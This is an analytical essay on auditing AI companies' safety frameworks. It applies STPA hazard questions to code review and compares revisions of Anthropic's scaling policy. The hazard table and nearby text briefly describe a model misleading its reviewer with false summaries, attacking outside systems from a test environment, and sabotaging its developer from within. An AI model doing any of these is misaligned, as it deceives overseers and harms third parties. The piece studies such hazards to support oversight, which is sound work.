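A coverage table can't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. A company that relies on brainstorming will find only what the people in the room happen to suggest. STPA, the method developed at MIT, instead has them ask the same four questions about every action that is meant to keep the system under control. Applied to the code review in R5, the answers might be:

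| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | Small changes skip the review. |
| What if the action itself causes harm? | The engineer trusts the model's misleading summary and approves harmful code. |
| What if it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The code runs in a test environment before the engineer reads it. |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The engineer reviews the first part of a long task but not the rest. |

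The question about timing reveals a fifth hazard. The model could attack outside systems from the test environment. The attack on Hugging Face allegedly began in a test environment too. Such an attack wouldn't violate R5, because an engineer would still review the code before the company used it. The company needs to add a column for this hazard, and none of its requirements clearly belongs there.

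Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

The questions work only if people describe the system accurately, and won't reveal an ability that nobody suspects a model has. Comparing the list with other companies' frameworks can help, since they don't all name the same hazards. Those companies' incident reports are also useful, and the adequacy assessment required by the EU's code is a good time to read them.

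A company can also keep some safeguards that don't depend on knowing the hazard, such as releasing a model to a few users first and being able to withdraw it quickly. In a coverage table these would look like R6, with no hazard linked to them. The company should record that these safeguards guard against unforeseen hazards, so that nobody deletes them as pointless.

### How a revision can open a gap

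A company can create a gap by editing its own framework. To find it, an auditor can fill in coverage tables for the old and new versions, compare them, and check whether each difference appears in the changelog. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping its old policies online and providing marked-up comparisons for several of its smaller updates, though not for the February 2026 rewrite.

The auditor should also consider the combined effect of changes. In October 2024, Anthropic extended one of its testing intervals from three months to six so that staff could test more thoroughly. In the same update, it replaced the fixed sixfold buffer with informal estimates. The changelog gives a sensible reason for each change but does not discuss the two together, even though a longer wait between tests calls for a larger buffer.

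### May 2025: insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of controls against the theft of model weights. Its scope originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, including employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone or a less skilled one under pressure from a government.

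The changelog connects this to particular hazards. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons misuse came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees might be capable of stealing a model. For automated research, it worried mainly about models sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stolen weights.

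That is a much better explanation than most rules get, but the small number of possible thieves is only partly reassuring, because one thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic can try to block a jailbreak once it finds out about it, but it could not recall a published copy.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its separate update log. That log identifies the excluded insiders, but the reasons are in the changelog.

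The hazard is now partly covered again. For models that can automate research, Anthropic's current policy recommends that the whole industry protect against even malicious employees with the highest level of access. The company's own plan is less demanding but includes searching development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

### February 2026: the rewrite

The February 2026 rewrite changed far more, but Anthropic gave it only two sentences in the changelog. In them, Anthropic calls the rewrite comprehensive and links to a post that summarizes the changes and gives the reasons for them, but names no hazards. GovAI compared the two versions and found several changes in what the policy covers.

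| Hazard | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Grouped with chemical and biological weapons | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Under active assessment, but not a formal category | Absent |
| Theft of weights by state hackers | Stronger security required at higher thresholds | Stronger security recommended for the industry |
| Sabotage by a model | Part of the case Anthropic had to make once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A category of its own, with a duty to report on the risk |

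GovAI found no explanation in Anthropic's new policy for why it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may now think these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, so some may remain against a harm that the policy no longer lists. If a classifier blocked questions about nuclear weapons in January, it could still have done so in March. But the policy would no longer include the reason for blocking them, and a later reviewer might remove the classifier to avoid blocking legitimate physicists.

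An auditor would also need to check Anthropic's other documents before calling this a gap. The company has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and it must still assess these risks under the EU's code. However, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended that framework and the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

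Anthropic made sabotage a category of its own, but dropped its promise to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. However, Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage reports for more capable models, partly to avoid relying on such a subjective judgement.

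The rewrite also removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. That promise would have had a "Yes" in every column of a coverage table. GovAI thinks dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although an escape clause had already made the promise conditional on what competitors did.

### May 2026: the biological threshold

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

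| | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives significant help | Replaces scarce experts, so that the team can design and deploy the weapon |
| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Scale of the catastrophe | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

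The May wording of the threshold covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, which the February wording left out. But it seems to exclude a model that helps an expert team a great deal without replacing its most important expert. Suppose a model cuts the time such a team needs to develop an extremely destructive weapon from five years to two, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. That model would probably be covered by the February wording but not by the May wording.

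The new wording has the advantage of giving testers something definite to measure. "Significant help" is vague, whereas Anthropic now describes the team and compares its prospects with what it could have done using the best models of 2023. Testers would still have to recheck earlier results, because a test designed for the February wording might not show whether a model can replace a specialist.

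In the changelog, Anthropic says only that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from this that the revision extended coverage to some hazards and removed it from others. Anthropic included a section on the new threshold in its August risk report, but that report came out more than two months after the change took effect.

A more useful entry would have taken three sentences: "This threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. It no longer covers models that speed up a team that still needs a leading specialist. For those models, we rely on the following safeguards." An empty list after the last sentence would have revealed the gap before the change was published.
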